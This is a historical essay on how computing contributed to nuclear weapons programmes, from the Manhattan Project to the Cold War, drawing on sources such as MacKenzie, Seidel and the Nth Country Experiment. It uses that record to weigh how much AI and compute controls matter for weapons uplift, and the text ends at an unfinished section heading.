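# Computing and nuclear weapons development: the historical record and what it says about AI uplift

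## What a nuclear weapons programme needs and where computing enters

Weapons designers have used electronic computers for almost as long as nuclear weapons have existed. As early as 1945, American designers ran calculations on ENIAC, an early computer at the University of Pennsylvania, to see whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, according to *DOE Needs to Improve Oversight of the $5 Billion Strategic Computing Initiative* (1999), a report by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress. The US weapons laboratories, which the Department of Energy (DOE) runs, went on to buy many of the fastest computers of each decade. For much of that time, the US government limited exports of such machines, partly to slow other countries' weapons work.

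The reasoning behind those limits is being used again, this time for artificial intelligence. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule limiting foreign access to AI chips. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists "developing more effective weapons of mass destruction" among the dangers that might follow from advanced AI in the wrong hands. (It uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where older rules used "AI", because a presidential order changed the official term.) The strength of that reason depends on what computing contributes to a weapon and on what a programme has to get some other way.

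### The ingredients

A state that wants nuclear weapons needs fissile material, meaning enriched uranium or plutonium, and the industrial plant to produce it. It also needs skilled people, a design, experiments to check the design, and a means of delivery such as an aircraft or a missile. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, the historian Michael Aaron Dennis gives a longer list, which he calls incomplete, adding money, a place to test, institutions that can manage large-scale construction, and computational power.

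Calculation helps with most of these, though very unevenly, and it cannot produce fissile material. It helps most with design, where it lets a team reject bad ideas on paper. Engineers also use it to plan industrial plant and aircraft, as they would for a refinery or an airliner, and experimenters use it to decide which measurements are worth making and to interpret the results. It only partly replaces skilled people, because much of what they know is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. Dennis estimates that the American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a productive weapons designer.

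Most of the money has gone into closing that last gap. By the end of 1945, the United States had spent about $1.89 billion, in the dollars of the time, on the Manhattan Project, its wartime bomb programme. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks this down by site, using figures from the official history. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, took 63 per cent, and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium, took 21 per cent. Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, took about 4 per cent.

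Those shares come from one unusual programme. The wartime project was rushed and pursued three enrichment technologies at once at Oak Ridge, as the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* describes, whereas a later programme could settle on one. But the ranking still held half a century later. In *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress on technology, rated nuclear weapons as harder and costlier to develop than chemical or biological ones, mainly because of the material. The equipment for producing it has few civilian uses, so governments can control it tightly. Even a simple domestic effort to make the material would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, the office estimated, and Iraq had spent 10 to 20 times the cost of a minimal programme.

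The supply of fissile material can determine a programme's schedule as well as its cost. The United States used its uranium bomb in 1945 without testing one first, which Dennis attributes to the plants being unable to produce enough uranium for another before January 1946. But material was not the only constraint. Some physicists on the project told younger colleagues that the problem would be solved once the raw materials were available, which Dennis counts as a failed prediction. The plutonium bomb later took up the full resources of Los Alamos, and doubt about whether it would work was one reason for Trinity, the first nuclear test, in July 1945.

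The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that a country does not need a high-performance computer (the official 1990s term for supercomputers and machines approaching them) to design a first-generation fission weapon, one that draws its energy from splitting heavy atoms. Strict limits on exporting such machines would therefore be "of minimal importance" compared with limits on the technology for making fissile material. This is compatible with the place of computational power on Dennis's list, because a programme has to do a good deal of arithmetic, but by 1993 an ordinary computer was enough for a first weapon. The judgement does not extend to the more advanced weapons that came later, for which the experienced weapons states did most of their computing.

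### Simulation and validation

A simulation is a calculation that follows a system forward through time in small steps. A weather forecasting program, for example, divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and gives each box a starting temperature, pressure, humidity and wind based on observations. It then uses the laws of physics to calculate those values a few minutes later, and repeats this step until it reaches the time of the forecast. A weapons code is a computer program that simulates how a weapon behaves.

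Weather forecasters can use a faster computer in two ways. They can make the grid boxes smaller, which may reveal a thunderstorm that the coarser grid missed. Halving the width of the boxes in all three directions gives eight times as many boxes, and the program usually has to take time steps half as long to stay accurate, so the arithmetic grows about sixteenfold. Alternatively, they can keep the same grid and run the forecast dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions to see how far the outcomes spread.

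Neither adds any measurements of the actual weather. In 1922 the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson published a trial forecast for a day in 1910, worked out by hand. He calculated that the pressure would rise by about 145 millibars in six hours, but the real pressure had barely changed. The error came mainly from his starting data. A modern computer using the same data and method would have reached the same wrong answer in well under a second. Richardson knew the answer was wrong only because he could compare it with barometer readings.

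That comparison of a simulation with the measured result of a real experiment or test is called validation. Verification checks only that the program carries out its calculations as intended, so Richardson's forecast could have passed verification and still failed validation.

Weather forecasters get fresh measurements every day. Weapons designers had to explode something. The United States has conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests, and Dennis, drawing on historians and sociologists who studied the designers, reports that between 10 and 30 per cent of them served to check the codes' predictions and not a particular weapon. Designers were often content if a result came within 25 per cent of the prediction. The General Accounting Office describes a loop in which tests supplied data for the computer models and the models helped designers interpret the tests, with an actual explosion usually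 the final judge of whether a weapon was safe and reliable. This is also part of its explanation of how designers managed with slow computers for so long: where a calculation left doubt, they could test. (The United States stopped testing in 1992, and its laboratories then needed far larger machines.)

A code that has matched many measured results deserves trust for similar cases, but less trust the more a new case differs from them. More computing power lets a designer explore unfamiliar cases faster, but it does not show which answers are right.

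### Measuring computing power

Until 2006, US export rules that limited fast computers measured speed in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), a rating calculated by formula from a machine's specifications. Scientists and most current AI laws use FLOP instead. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a number with a fractional part. FLOP per second, which measures a machine's speed, is easily confused with total FLOP, which measures how much arithmetic went into a job such as training an AI model.

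One MTOPS is roughly a million FLOP per second, so 1,000 MTOPS is roughly a billion. The conversion is inexact because the MTOPS formula also counted whole-number arithmetic and gave less weight to operations on shorter numbers.

According to the General Accounting Office, American designers created the weapons in the 1999 stockpile on computers that performed between several million and a few billion operations per second (several to a few thousand MTOPS). A current smartphone is faster. The office also reported that the Department of Energy wanted a machine by 2004 that could perform 100 trillion operations per second, or about 100 million MTOPS. Running continuously at that speed, the machine would need about 3,000 years to perform 10^25 operations, the total at which European AI law places extra duties on a model's developer.

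All such ratings describe how fast the hardware could run if it never had to wait. But processors wait for data from memory, and in a large machine they also wait for each other, so a demanding simulation often runs at a tenth of the rated speed or less. AI training mostly uses short, imprecise numbers, while physical simulation usually needs long ones. A chip's advertised AI speed can be tens of times its speed on long numbers, so an AI machine and an older scientific computer with the same advertised speed may be very unequal for weapons work.

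### Who gets the uplift

Uplift is how much a tool increases someone's ability to do a task. If a team has a 30 per cent chance of finishing a task unaided and a 50 per cent chance with a program, the program's uplift for that team is 20 percentage points. One can also measure it in time or money saved.

A tool's uplift depends on who uses it. A translation app helps a tourist a lot but does nothing for someone fluent in both languages. A user with more expertise can also gain more. Software that finds tumours in scans helps a hospital with a scanner more than a village clinic without one, although the clinic has much less expertise. The starting point also changes over time. A newcomer in 2026 already has a laptop, a search engine and a large published literature, so an AI system's uplift is whatever it adds to those.

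Two kinds of user matter most. An established programme is a state programme that already has weapons, test results and experienced designers. A newcomer is a state or group trying to make its first weapon. If both had the same supercomputer, the established programme could run finer simulations, check them against its archive of tests and have experienced designers judge the output. The newcomer could run simulations but would have no archive to check them against, and probably no fissile material. This suggests that fast computers favour established programmes, but the same may not be true of every tool. One that answers questions or explains a failed experiment might help a newcomer a good deal, even if it did little for an established programme.

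It also matters whether a claim of uplift is about one task or the whole project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newcomer needs eight years to produce its fissile material and, over the same period, three years to design a weapon. A tool that halves the design time helps the designers a great deal, but the first weapon still arrives in year eight. If design were the slower part, as it threatened to be for the plutonium bomb in 1945, the same tool would bring the date forward. Claims about uplift are hard to interpret when they leave out the other work that could delay the weapon.

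### Three kinds of compute control

Compute controls are legal limits on who may buy, rent or use large amounts of computing power. The oldest kind is the export licence for hardware, which a seller must get from the government before shipping a machine or chip above some level of performance to certain destinations. The United States already required licences for advanced chips going to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Its rule of November 2026 also requires them for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on.

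A second kind lets people buy and use computing freely but imposes duties above a threshold. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, as the Commission's *General FAQ* sets out. Because the FLOP count is only a proxy for capability, the developer may also argue that its model is less capable than the figure implies. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The threshold may change, as the Commission is reviewing it. California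 set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's law, which has its own disclosure and incident-reporting duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027, the law firm Davis Polk notes.

Some controls also cover remote access. A company that cannot import advanced chips may still rent time on them in a data centre in a third country, so that only data crosses a border. The main US export law, passed in 2018, does not explicitly address this. Senator McCormick's office (2025), promoting a bill to close the gap, argued that the Bureau of Industry and Security had no authority to require a licence for such rentals. The bureau's 2026 rule instead regulates the hardware, requiring anyone who supplies advanced chips to get a licence if they know that the data centre receiving them will provide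 significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau presented this as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it handles. For the 16-bit numbers common in AI, that comes to about 750,000 trillion operations per second, more than a hundred million times the speed of the computers American designers used to create the weapons in the 1999 stockpile. So none of these newer limits could keep a newcomer from the amount of computing that sufficed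 for those weapons. The limits could slow a weapons programme only if very large amounts of computing, or the AI models they produce, add something that smaller amounts do not. The history since 1943 offers evidence on that if one asks, for each episode, whether more computing changed what a programme could do and whether withholding it mattered.

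## Computers at the American weapons laboratories, 1943 to 1992

When Los Alamos opened in 1943, its director, Robert Oppenheimer, had no plans for a large computing operation, but the laboratory had one within a year (Archer 2021, *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*). The physicists began with desk calculators, electric machines that could add, subtract, multiply and divide. In the summer of 1943 the laboratory set up a pool of people to operate them, at first the wives of technical staff and later members of the Women's Army Corps. Mary Frankel, who prepared their work, wrote out every operation on a sheet: find one number here, find another there, add them, halve the result.

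By the autumn, one calculation for the uranium bomb was more than the pool could handle. Dana Mitchell, who bought the laboratory's equipment, suggested trying IBM's punched-card machines. Businesses used them for accounting, but he had seen astronomers at Columbia University calculate with them. The machines arrived in April 1944. IBM did not know where they were going and could not send anyone to set them up, so Richard Feynman and two other physicists assembled them.

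The staff soon used the machines for the plutonium bomb as well. The first such calculation took three months, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Computing on the mesa* (2020), but Feynman cut the time to less than three weeks. His team ran two or three decks of cards through the machines at once, each at a different stage, according to the historian Robert Seidel's *From Mars to Minerva*. The operators had to check every calculation and repeat perhaps a third of them. In July 1945 the results of the Trinity test agreed with the predictions.

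Seidel calls these calculations crucial to the plutonium bomb. Another historian, Peter Galison, judges that simulation improved the first fission weapons but remained "somewhat auxiliary". Both may be right, because the laboratory could also learn from experiments. When the mathematician John von Neumann could not get an answer with desk calculators, he proposed small-scale experiments. The hydrogen bomb depends on fusion, the joining of light atoms. Galison argues that simulation became essential to developing it because physicists could study fission in a reactor but had no way of producing controlled fusion.

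Work on the hydrogen bomb also led Los Alamos to use ENIAC. The Army had paid for the machine to calculate artillery tables. Von Neumann, who advised both the Army's ballistics laboratory and Los Alamos, told the physicists about it, according to Metropolis (1987), who was one of them. ENIAC took 30 seconds to do a calculation that would have taken a person 20 hours. Even so, a simplified version of the hydrogen bomb problem used 95 per cent of its capacity, Seidel reports, and computers that could run the full version were six years away. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the results of this first run as largely inconclusive.

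### The Monte Carlo method

Work on ENIAC also produced the Monte Carlo method, which scientists now use in almost every field. *Hitting the Jackpot* (Summerscales, 2023) traces the idea to 1946, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam was playing solitaire while recovering from brain surgery and wondered what his chances of winning were. A pack of cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, too many to work through, but he could estimate his chances by playing a hundred games and counting his wins.

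The same idea gives an estimate of pi. A circle that just fits inside a square covers pi/4 of it, or about 78.5 per cent. If points in the square are chosen at random, the fraction that land inside the circle, multiplied by four, is an estimate of pi. With N points, the typical error is about 1.64 divided by the square root of N, or roughly 0.05 for 1,000 points and 0.005 for 100,000. Each further decimal place therefore takes a hundred times as many points. The calculation is tedious by hand but easy for a computer, and a faster computer can always use more points to reduce the error.

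Ulam and von Neumann worked out how to do this kind of sampling on ENIAC, and Nicholas Metropolis named the method Monte Carlo, after the casino. Los Alamos National Laboratory dates the first run to 1947. *Los Alamos Bets On ENIAC* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014), which reconstructs the program from archives, dates it to April 1948, and Summerscales also gives spring 1948. The calculations stayed secret for a decade, but Ulam toured the country lecturing on the method.

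More samples reduce random error but do not correct a mistake in the assumptions. If Ulam's pack had been missing an ace, a million games would have produced a very precise estimate of how often he would win with that pack, but the estimate could still have been wrong for a full one.

### Bigger machines

ENIAC was in Pennsylvania and then Maryland, had little memory, and at first needed rewiring for every new problem. Los Alamos therefore built its own computer, MANIAC, and finished it in 1952. According to the Computer History Museum's *Establishing a Pattern*, MANIAC did the calculations for the first hydrogen bomb, which the United States exploded that November. But Los Alamos had already demonstrated fusion in a May 1951 test, using human calculators, punched-card machines and time on computers elsewhere for the calculations.

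A second weapons laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952. It ordered its first computer, a Univac-1, before it officially opened, according to the Energy Department's timeline *60 Years of Computing at Lawrence Livermore National Lab* (2015). From then on the two laboratories bought most of their machines from industry. The table lists the main ones, drawing largely on Los Alamos's history and on Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *From Kilobytes to Petabytes in 50 Years* (2002). The speeds are rough, and several are calculated from statements of how many times faster one machine was than another.

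| Machine | Laboratory and date | Operations per second | Why the laboratory wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANIAC | Los Alamos, 1952 | Up to 10,000 | To work on the hydrogen bomb without borrowing distant machines |
| Univac-1 | Livermore, 1953 | A few hundred | To predict how the new laboratory's first designs would behave |
| IBM 701 | Los Alamos, 1953; Livermore, 1954 | About 5,000 | To run the same kinds of calculation faster |
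| LARC | Livermore, 1960 | A few hundred thousand | To run much larger design calculations, which became urgent when testing paused in 1958 |
| Stretch | Los Alamos, 1961 | About 1 million | To run weapons codes too large for earlier machines |
| Control Data 6600 | Livermore, 1964; Los Alamos, 1966 | Several million | To predict test results in advance, as tests became more expensive |
| Control Data 7600 | Both, from 1969 | Tens of millions | To serve more users and more complicated codes |
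| Cray-1 | Both, from 1976 | Over 100 million | To add detail to simulations while the number of tests fell |
| Cray X-MP and Y-MP | Both, 1980s | Hundreds of millions to a few billion | To begin simulating weapons in three dimensions |

The machines from the 6600 onwards cover the range of speeds that the General Accounting Office gave for the computers behind the 1999 stockpile.

### How far the laboratories shaped the industry

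The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how far supercomputers were a by-product of the bomb, interviewing staff at Los Alamos and Livermore about what they had bought and what they had asked for. He found that the laboratories had a large influence on the supercomputer industry as a whole but surprisingly little on the internal design of the machines. The study first appeared in 1991 as *The Influence of the Los Alamos and Livermore National Laboratories* and was later included in his book *Knowing Machines*.

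The laboratories' money mattered most to computer makers in the early years. Of the eight Stretch computers that IBM sold, four went to nuclear research and development, including one each to the French and British programmes. Livermore bought a Control Data 6600 about a year and a half before it really worked, because the development costs threatened to overwhelm the young company. The laboratories later bought about ten of their chosen machine in each generation. By the 1980s this was a small part of the market, as Cray Research had installed at least 147 computers of the X-MP family.

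Computer makers also valued a laboratory's approval. Cray Research lent Los Alamos its first Cray-1 free for six months in 1976. The laboratory sent it back because its memory could not correct its own errors. Cray added error correction to later machines, and Los Alamos acquired five of them.

The laboratories did less well when they tried to specify a whole machine. Livermore insisted that LARC use transistors instead of vacuum tubes, and the machine cost $19 million to develop, against a bid of $2.85 million. By the time it arrived, it was only about twice as fast as a machine IBM was selling commercially. Livermore later asked for a computer with a radically new structure, and Control Data built the STAR-100. Its designers had no clearance to see real weapons codes, so Livermore gave them a declassified fragment as a benchmark. The STAR-100 ran the fragment seven times as fast as the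 7600, more than the fivefold speedup the contract required. But it successfully ran only twelve of Livermore's several hundred weapons codes, because the real codes had frequent branches (points where a program chooses what to do next) that slowed the machine down and that the fragment lacked. One member of staff told MacKenzie that they "didn't do any physics" for seven years.

Secrecy was part of the trouble, but the laboratories also ran very different types of calculations, and no single computer design was best for all of them. Seymour Cray, who designed the 6600, the 7600 and the Cray-1, succeeded by listening to the laboratories without building for them alone. His machines also had to suit the National Security Agency, which wanted them for codebreaking. In the 1980s Los Alamos could not persuade Cray Research to add hardware for finding bugs in programs.

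MacKenzie thinks supercomputers would have existed without the weapons laboratories, but that the industry would have put less weight on speed at arithmetic with fractional numbers. Business users cared little about that kind of speed, codebreakers wanted other capabilities, and weather forecasters lacked the money to shape the industry's priorities. Livermore also did much to popularise measuring computer speed by counting such operations per second, and the industry adopted a set of the laboratory's sample programs as a standard test. Today's AI laws count the same kind of operation, but they count the total used to train a model rather than the number per second.

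Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory claims more in its own account of its dealings with manufacturers. It credits its staff with contributions to programming languages, time-sharing (which lets several people use one computer at once) and methods for restarting interrupted jobs, and says other examples are too numerous to list. Most of the contributions it names are software, whereas MacKenzie was mainly asking about hardware, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to.

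### Adjusting codes to tests

The laboratories' codes also made them cautious about new machines. A weapons code contains approximations, and designers adjusted its results to match measurements from nuclear tests. Rewriting a code for a radically different computer might require new approximations, which Livermore staff told MacKenzie would need new nuclear tests. Designers therefore preferred improving an old code to starting again. MacKenzie suggests that this is one reason the laboratories were slow to adopt computers with thousands of small processors, which needed a different style of programming.

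The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) reports that a number of new designs did not behave as expected in the 1,032 nuclear tests the United States carried out between 1945 and 1992. The pace fell from about 40 tests a year in the 1960s to roughly half that in later decades. Designers still defended testing, but MacKenzie found that they increasingly saw it as a way to validate their computer codes and less as a separate source of knowledge.

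Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), three Livermore managers, explained in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* why weapon codes could not do without nuclear testing. A code had to leave out some of the physics, they wrote, and an error early in a simulation grew later. Measurements that might have located the error were hard to make inside an explosion. They called weapon design "largely an empirical science". They reported that designers usually predicted the first test of a new design well, partly because such designs stayed close to proven ones and left generous margins. Predictions became less reliable as designers cut those margins. Two recent warheads had exploded less powerfully than experienced designers had predicted, and nobody could explain why even afterwards.

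Miller and colleagues were arguing against tighter limits on testing, and their laboratory's budget and standing depended partly on the outcome. They reported that a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had later needed nuclear tests to resolve problems. Critics replied that the laboratories had not tested those weapons thoroughly enough before introducing them. The managers answered that no weapon is ever thoroughly tested, because it is impractical to test every condition it might meet. They also conceded that designers had fixed most problems without a test, using judgement gained from earlier tests, which is a form of tacit knowledge. The two unexplained warheads are stronger evidence than the statistic, because the people best placed to make predictions about them got those predictions wrong.

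### What the extra speed was worth

Los Alamos National Laboratory says it bought more computing in the 1960s partly to avoid paying for failed tests. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere and under water, and testing underground cost more, so scientists hoped to catch failures by simulating tests first. This is plausible, but the laboratory does not say how many failures it avoided, and neither MacKenzie nor Seidel gives a count. The fall in the number of tests is poor evidence of savings, since cost and politics also reduced testing.

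The best specific example of a computer saving weapons designers time is IBM's Stretch. It disappointed its buyers because IBM had promised 100 times the power of its earlier 704 and delivered about 35 times. But it had enough memory to hold a more detailed weapons code than any earlier machine could. MacKenzie and Seidel both report that during the American test series of April to November 1962, designers used Stretch to redesign weapons and test them again before the series ended. The better computer let the programme learn more from its tests, but only because the programme could go on testing.

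Claims that computing made weapons smaller or lighter are harder to assess. Designers used codes to pursue more explosive power for a given weight, but they changed the codes, computers and designs together and tested throughout. Officials also credited different causes at different times. In 1987, with testing under threat, Miller and colleagues wrote that the United States could not have cut its stockpile's total explosive power by 75 per cent without nuclear tests. In 2015, long after testing had stopped, the director of Los Alamos, Charles McMillan, told The Next Platform, a technology news site, that ever more powerful computers had led to the current deterrent. A caption in the Computer History Museum's *The Roots of Supercomputing* goes further, suggesting that supercomputers can "eliminate" the building and testing of bombs in the design process, but the American designers of this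 period never worked without building and testing.

Some evidence suggests that the laboratories would have found a use for almost any increase in speed. The IBM 701 was 12 times faster than the Univac-1, but Livermore's runs still took about 100 hours on average because scientists used the extra speed to add detail. MacKenzie found that decades later, when computers were enormously faster, designers still chose calculations that would fit into a convenient slot, such as overnight. The laboratories also sometimes sought faster computers without a particular question in mind. In 1954 von Neumann favoured asking manufacturers for the most advanced machine possible, and Livermore took that approach for LARC. Competition between Los Alamos and Livermore added to the demand for speed.

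Constant running times do not prove that the added computing power was wasted, since a weather service may run its forecast for the same hour every morning for 30 years and still produce much better forecasts at the end. The laboratories also considered more than speed when they bought computers. In the 1980s they declined to buy some very fast machines that did not suit their codes. In the mid-1960s a Los Alamos committee narrowly preferred a cheaper, slower offer from IBM to the Control Data 6600, then the most powerful computer in the world, which was extremely difficult to program. The laboratory signed for the 6600 only after IBM backed out. *Purchasing Power* (Cameron 2017) describes that choice as a contentious negotiation between computing experts and users who disagreed about what computing was for.

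Faster computers were still worth having for an established weapons programme at the end of the Cold War, but their benefit had shrunk. The people MacKenzie interviewed estimated that the weapons of the 1970s were about twice as good as those of the 1960s by the measures they cared about, and that the next decade's gain was smaller. By the late 1980s even a 10 per cent improvement was hard to achieve, although the laboratories' best computers were more than a hundred times faster than in the mid-1960s. Part of the reason is surely that designers had already made the easier improvements.

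## How other states built first weapons with little computing

Other states built their first nuclear weapons with much less computing than the American laboratories had. The Soviet Union, the next to build one, did so without an electronic computer.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Monoskop's *Computing and cybernetics in CEE*, an online history covering central and eastern Europe, dates the first Soviet computer to 1950, and TechRadar's *Secrets of communist computing* dates the larger BESM and Strela machines to 1953. In September 1950 the director of a Moscow computing institute told his staff that Soviet computing was 10 to 15 years behind American, according to *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War* (Gerovitch, 2001). Soviet physicists must therefore have done the calculations for their first bomb by hand or on simpler machines. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist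 who worked at Los Alamos and spied for the Soviet Union, had also given them a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb.

Britain followed in 1952. The 1995 article *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, by MacKenzie and his Edinburgh colleague Graham Spinardi, compares the programmes that had succeeded by then. It describes British designers working through a simulation on mechanical calculators, much as Los Alamos had done in 1943.

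The best-known testimony about China is from Fang Lizhi, a physicist who later became a prominent dissident. He recalls in *The Big Bang* that his group of 12 used abacuses because it had no electric calculators. The group was studying reactor theory, so his account shows how scarce calculating machines were in one part of the nuclear programme, but not what the bomb designers had by 1964.

The table sets out the dates, mostly from MacKenzie and Spinardi, next to the evidence on computing.

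| Country | Work began | First test or weapon | Evidence on computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1945 | Test, 1949 | Monoskop dates the first Soviet computer to 1950 |
| Britain | 1947 | Test, 1952 | MacKenzie and Spinardi describe bomb calculations on mechanical calculators |
| France | 1955 | Test, 1960 | Little known before the test; an IBM Stretch afterwards |
| China | 1955 | Test, 1964 | Fang recalls abacuses in reactor research; little known about bomb design |
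| India | About 1964 | Test, 1974 | Little known |
| South Africa | 1971 | Untested weapon, 1979 | Little known |
| Pakistan | About 1974 | Weapon at an uncertain date; tests in 1998 | Little known |

"Little known" here means only that MacKenzie and Spinardi do not discuss the matter; histories of the individual programmes may have more. Businesses and universities in many countries were buying computers by the 1960s, so the later programmes probably had more computing than the Soviet Union did in 1949.

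Later programmes were not quicker, which suggests that a shortage of computing was not the main thing holding newcomers back. India took about ten years and South Africa eight, against four for the Soviet Union. This evidence is weak, however, because the programmes differed in almost everything else, so the effect of computing cannot be isolated. Stalin gave his bomb the highest priority in the country. China officially started work in January 1955, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), and lost its main foreign helper halfway through. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) describes how the Soviet Union helped China set up a nuclear industry, then decided not to send a promised teaching model of a bomb, and had withdrawn its last advisers by August 1960. China tested its bomb four years later.

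### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964, the Livermore laboratory set out to test more directly whether a few capable physicists could produce a credible weapon design from unclassified publications alone. American analysts had worried in the 1950s about which state would be the fourth to get nuclear weapons. After France became the fourth in 1960, they began to speak of the "Nth country", meaning whichever state came next.

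David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, began the work in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined them the next year, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The laboratory expected the experiment to take a year, but it took three, with the participants working part-time. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes government records, used newly declassified documents to summarise the experiment's conclusion that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. In a notice at the time, the State Department told officials that the three had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design".

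It is harder to say whether the design would have worked. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, pointed out that censors had removed almost everything bearing on the question from the published report. The remaining text reported that two Livermore reviewers had checked the design with weapons codes that the participants could not use, and that their results disagreed with the participants' figures. The reviewers thought that confidence in the predicted explosive power was unwarranted. Dobson, however, remembered James Frank, a senior Livermore designer, telling the participants that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Wellerstein concluded that there was no evidence of success. The records released since then include Frank's introduction to a classified briefing, in which he told officials that the experiment had succeeded.

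Frank's statement deserves some weight because he was an experienced designer and knew the details, but it is still an expert's opinion about a bomb that nobody built. It is also compatible with the reviewers' doubts, since a weapon can explode with considerable force and still not perform as its designers predicted. The reviewers could see the discrepancy because, unlike the participants, they had codes that Livermore had adjusted to the results of real tests.

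In other ways they were better off than a real newcomer. They could use Livermore's computers for unclassified calculations, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a team without a computer could do. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), they could also describe an experiment in writing and have anonymous bomb designers send back a calculated result. A newcomer would have had to build the equipment, run the experiment and interpret the results. When officials asked Frank whether any three physicists could have done it, he suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and the laboratory had chosen them for their ability to do independent research.

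Livermore made the participants communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could accidentally give away an answer through a facial expression.

The experiment showed that secrecy about design was a weaker barrier than many people had assumed, but it produced only a paper design. The participants did not have to obtain fissile material, make the parts to the required standard or assemble them, and Wellerstein complains that headlines about students who "built" a bomb overlook this. Nautilus concludes that fissile material, not know-how, limited newcomers. The emphasis on fissile material fits the costs of the Manhattan Project, but ruling out know-how goes too far, because know-how includes the ability to manufacture a design, which Livermore's experiment did not test.

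### Knowledge that designers could not write down

MacKenzie and Spinardi, writing about manufacture and judgement, argue that written information is not enough to make a nuclear weapon, because the work also depends on tacit knowledge. They compare this knowledge to knowing how to ride a bicycle, which people learn by trying and falling off rather than from a textbook.

Their evidence includes interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, including designers and the computing specialists who supported them. The interviews covered only unclassified matters and dealt with how people design weapons, not with the features of any particular weapon. By then the American laboratories had put as much of their knowledge as they could into weapons codes, some of them a million lines long, but the designers insisted that the codes were incomplete. One said that a code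 explained at best 95 per cent of what happened, and sometimes only 50 per cent.

To fill the gap, designers relied on what they called judgement, a sense of what would work and which parts of a code to trust. They developed it over years of comparing predictions with test results and having senior colleagues criticize their proposals. One designer tried to write it all down in a classified textbook but gave up, saying the subject was "too dynamic". The interviewees thought a new designer needed about five years to become useful. One estimated that the whole country had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

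Factories also depended on designers' judgement. When a component had a small scratch, a designer had to decide whether the scratch mattered, since testing or discarding every such part would have cost too much. Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 questions like this a month for each weapon system.

### The trouble with copying

MacKenzie and Spinardi looked at what happened when states tried to copy a working bomb from a description. If written knowledge were enough, a state with a good description and the necessary material should have been able to do this without much difficulty.

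The Soviet designers took slightly longer to copy the American plutonium bomb from Fuchs's description than the Americans had taken to invent it. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people to staff the first weapons centre. Officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later wrote that the stolen information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, and that his scientists and engineers had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. The worst problems were in engineering and production.

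Britain took five years to build its first bomb, although more than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. After the war they wrote a manual from memory that they hoped would spare them most of the American effort. They knew very well what the finished bomb should contain but much less about how to make the parts, and their bomb differed from the American original. In 1944 planners had imagined an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, but by the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people outside its industrial workforce, over 1,000 of them on the weapon itself.

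The same thing seems to have happened in Pakistan. American officials said that China had given Pakistan a detailed design of a bomb China had already tested, but the Pakistanis needed several years to master part of it. One official said that owning a cookbook does not mean "you can make a cake on the first try". The evidence here is thinner because it rests on what US officials told reporters about a secret programme.

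All three states also had to produce their own fissile material, which makes it hard to tell how much of the delay came from design. Livermore's early failures are easier to attribute to design because the new laboratory could draw on the national stock of material. It also had access to all the written records of Los Alamos, but most of its staff had never designed a weapon. Its first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed, and one explosion was so weak that it left the supporting tower standing. Livermore had no successful test until March 1955.

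Livermore is an imperfect example because it deliberately tried a new design, which was more likely to fail than a copy of a proven one. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that the first tests of every foreign programme up to the time they wrote appeared to have succeeded, which is surprising if skill is so hard to acquire without contact with an experienced team. (North Korea's first test, in 2006, was probably an exception, because its explosion was much weaker than that of any earlier first test.) The most likely explanation is that the newcomers acquired the skill slowly, before they tested anything.

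### Could the weapons be "uninvented"?

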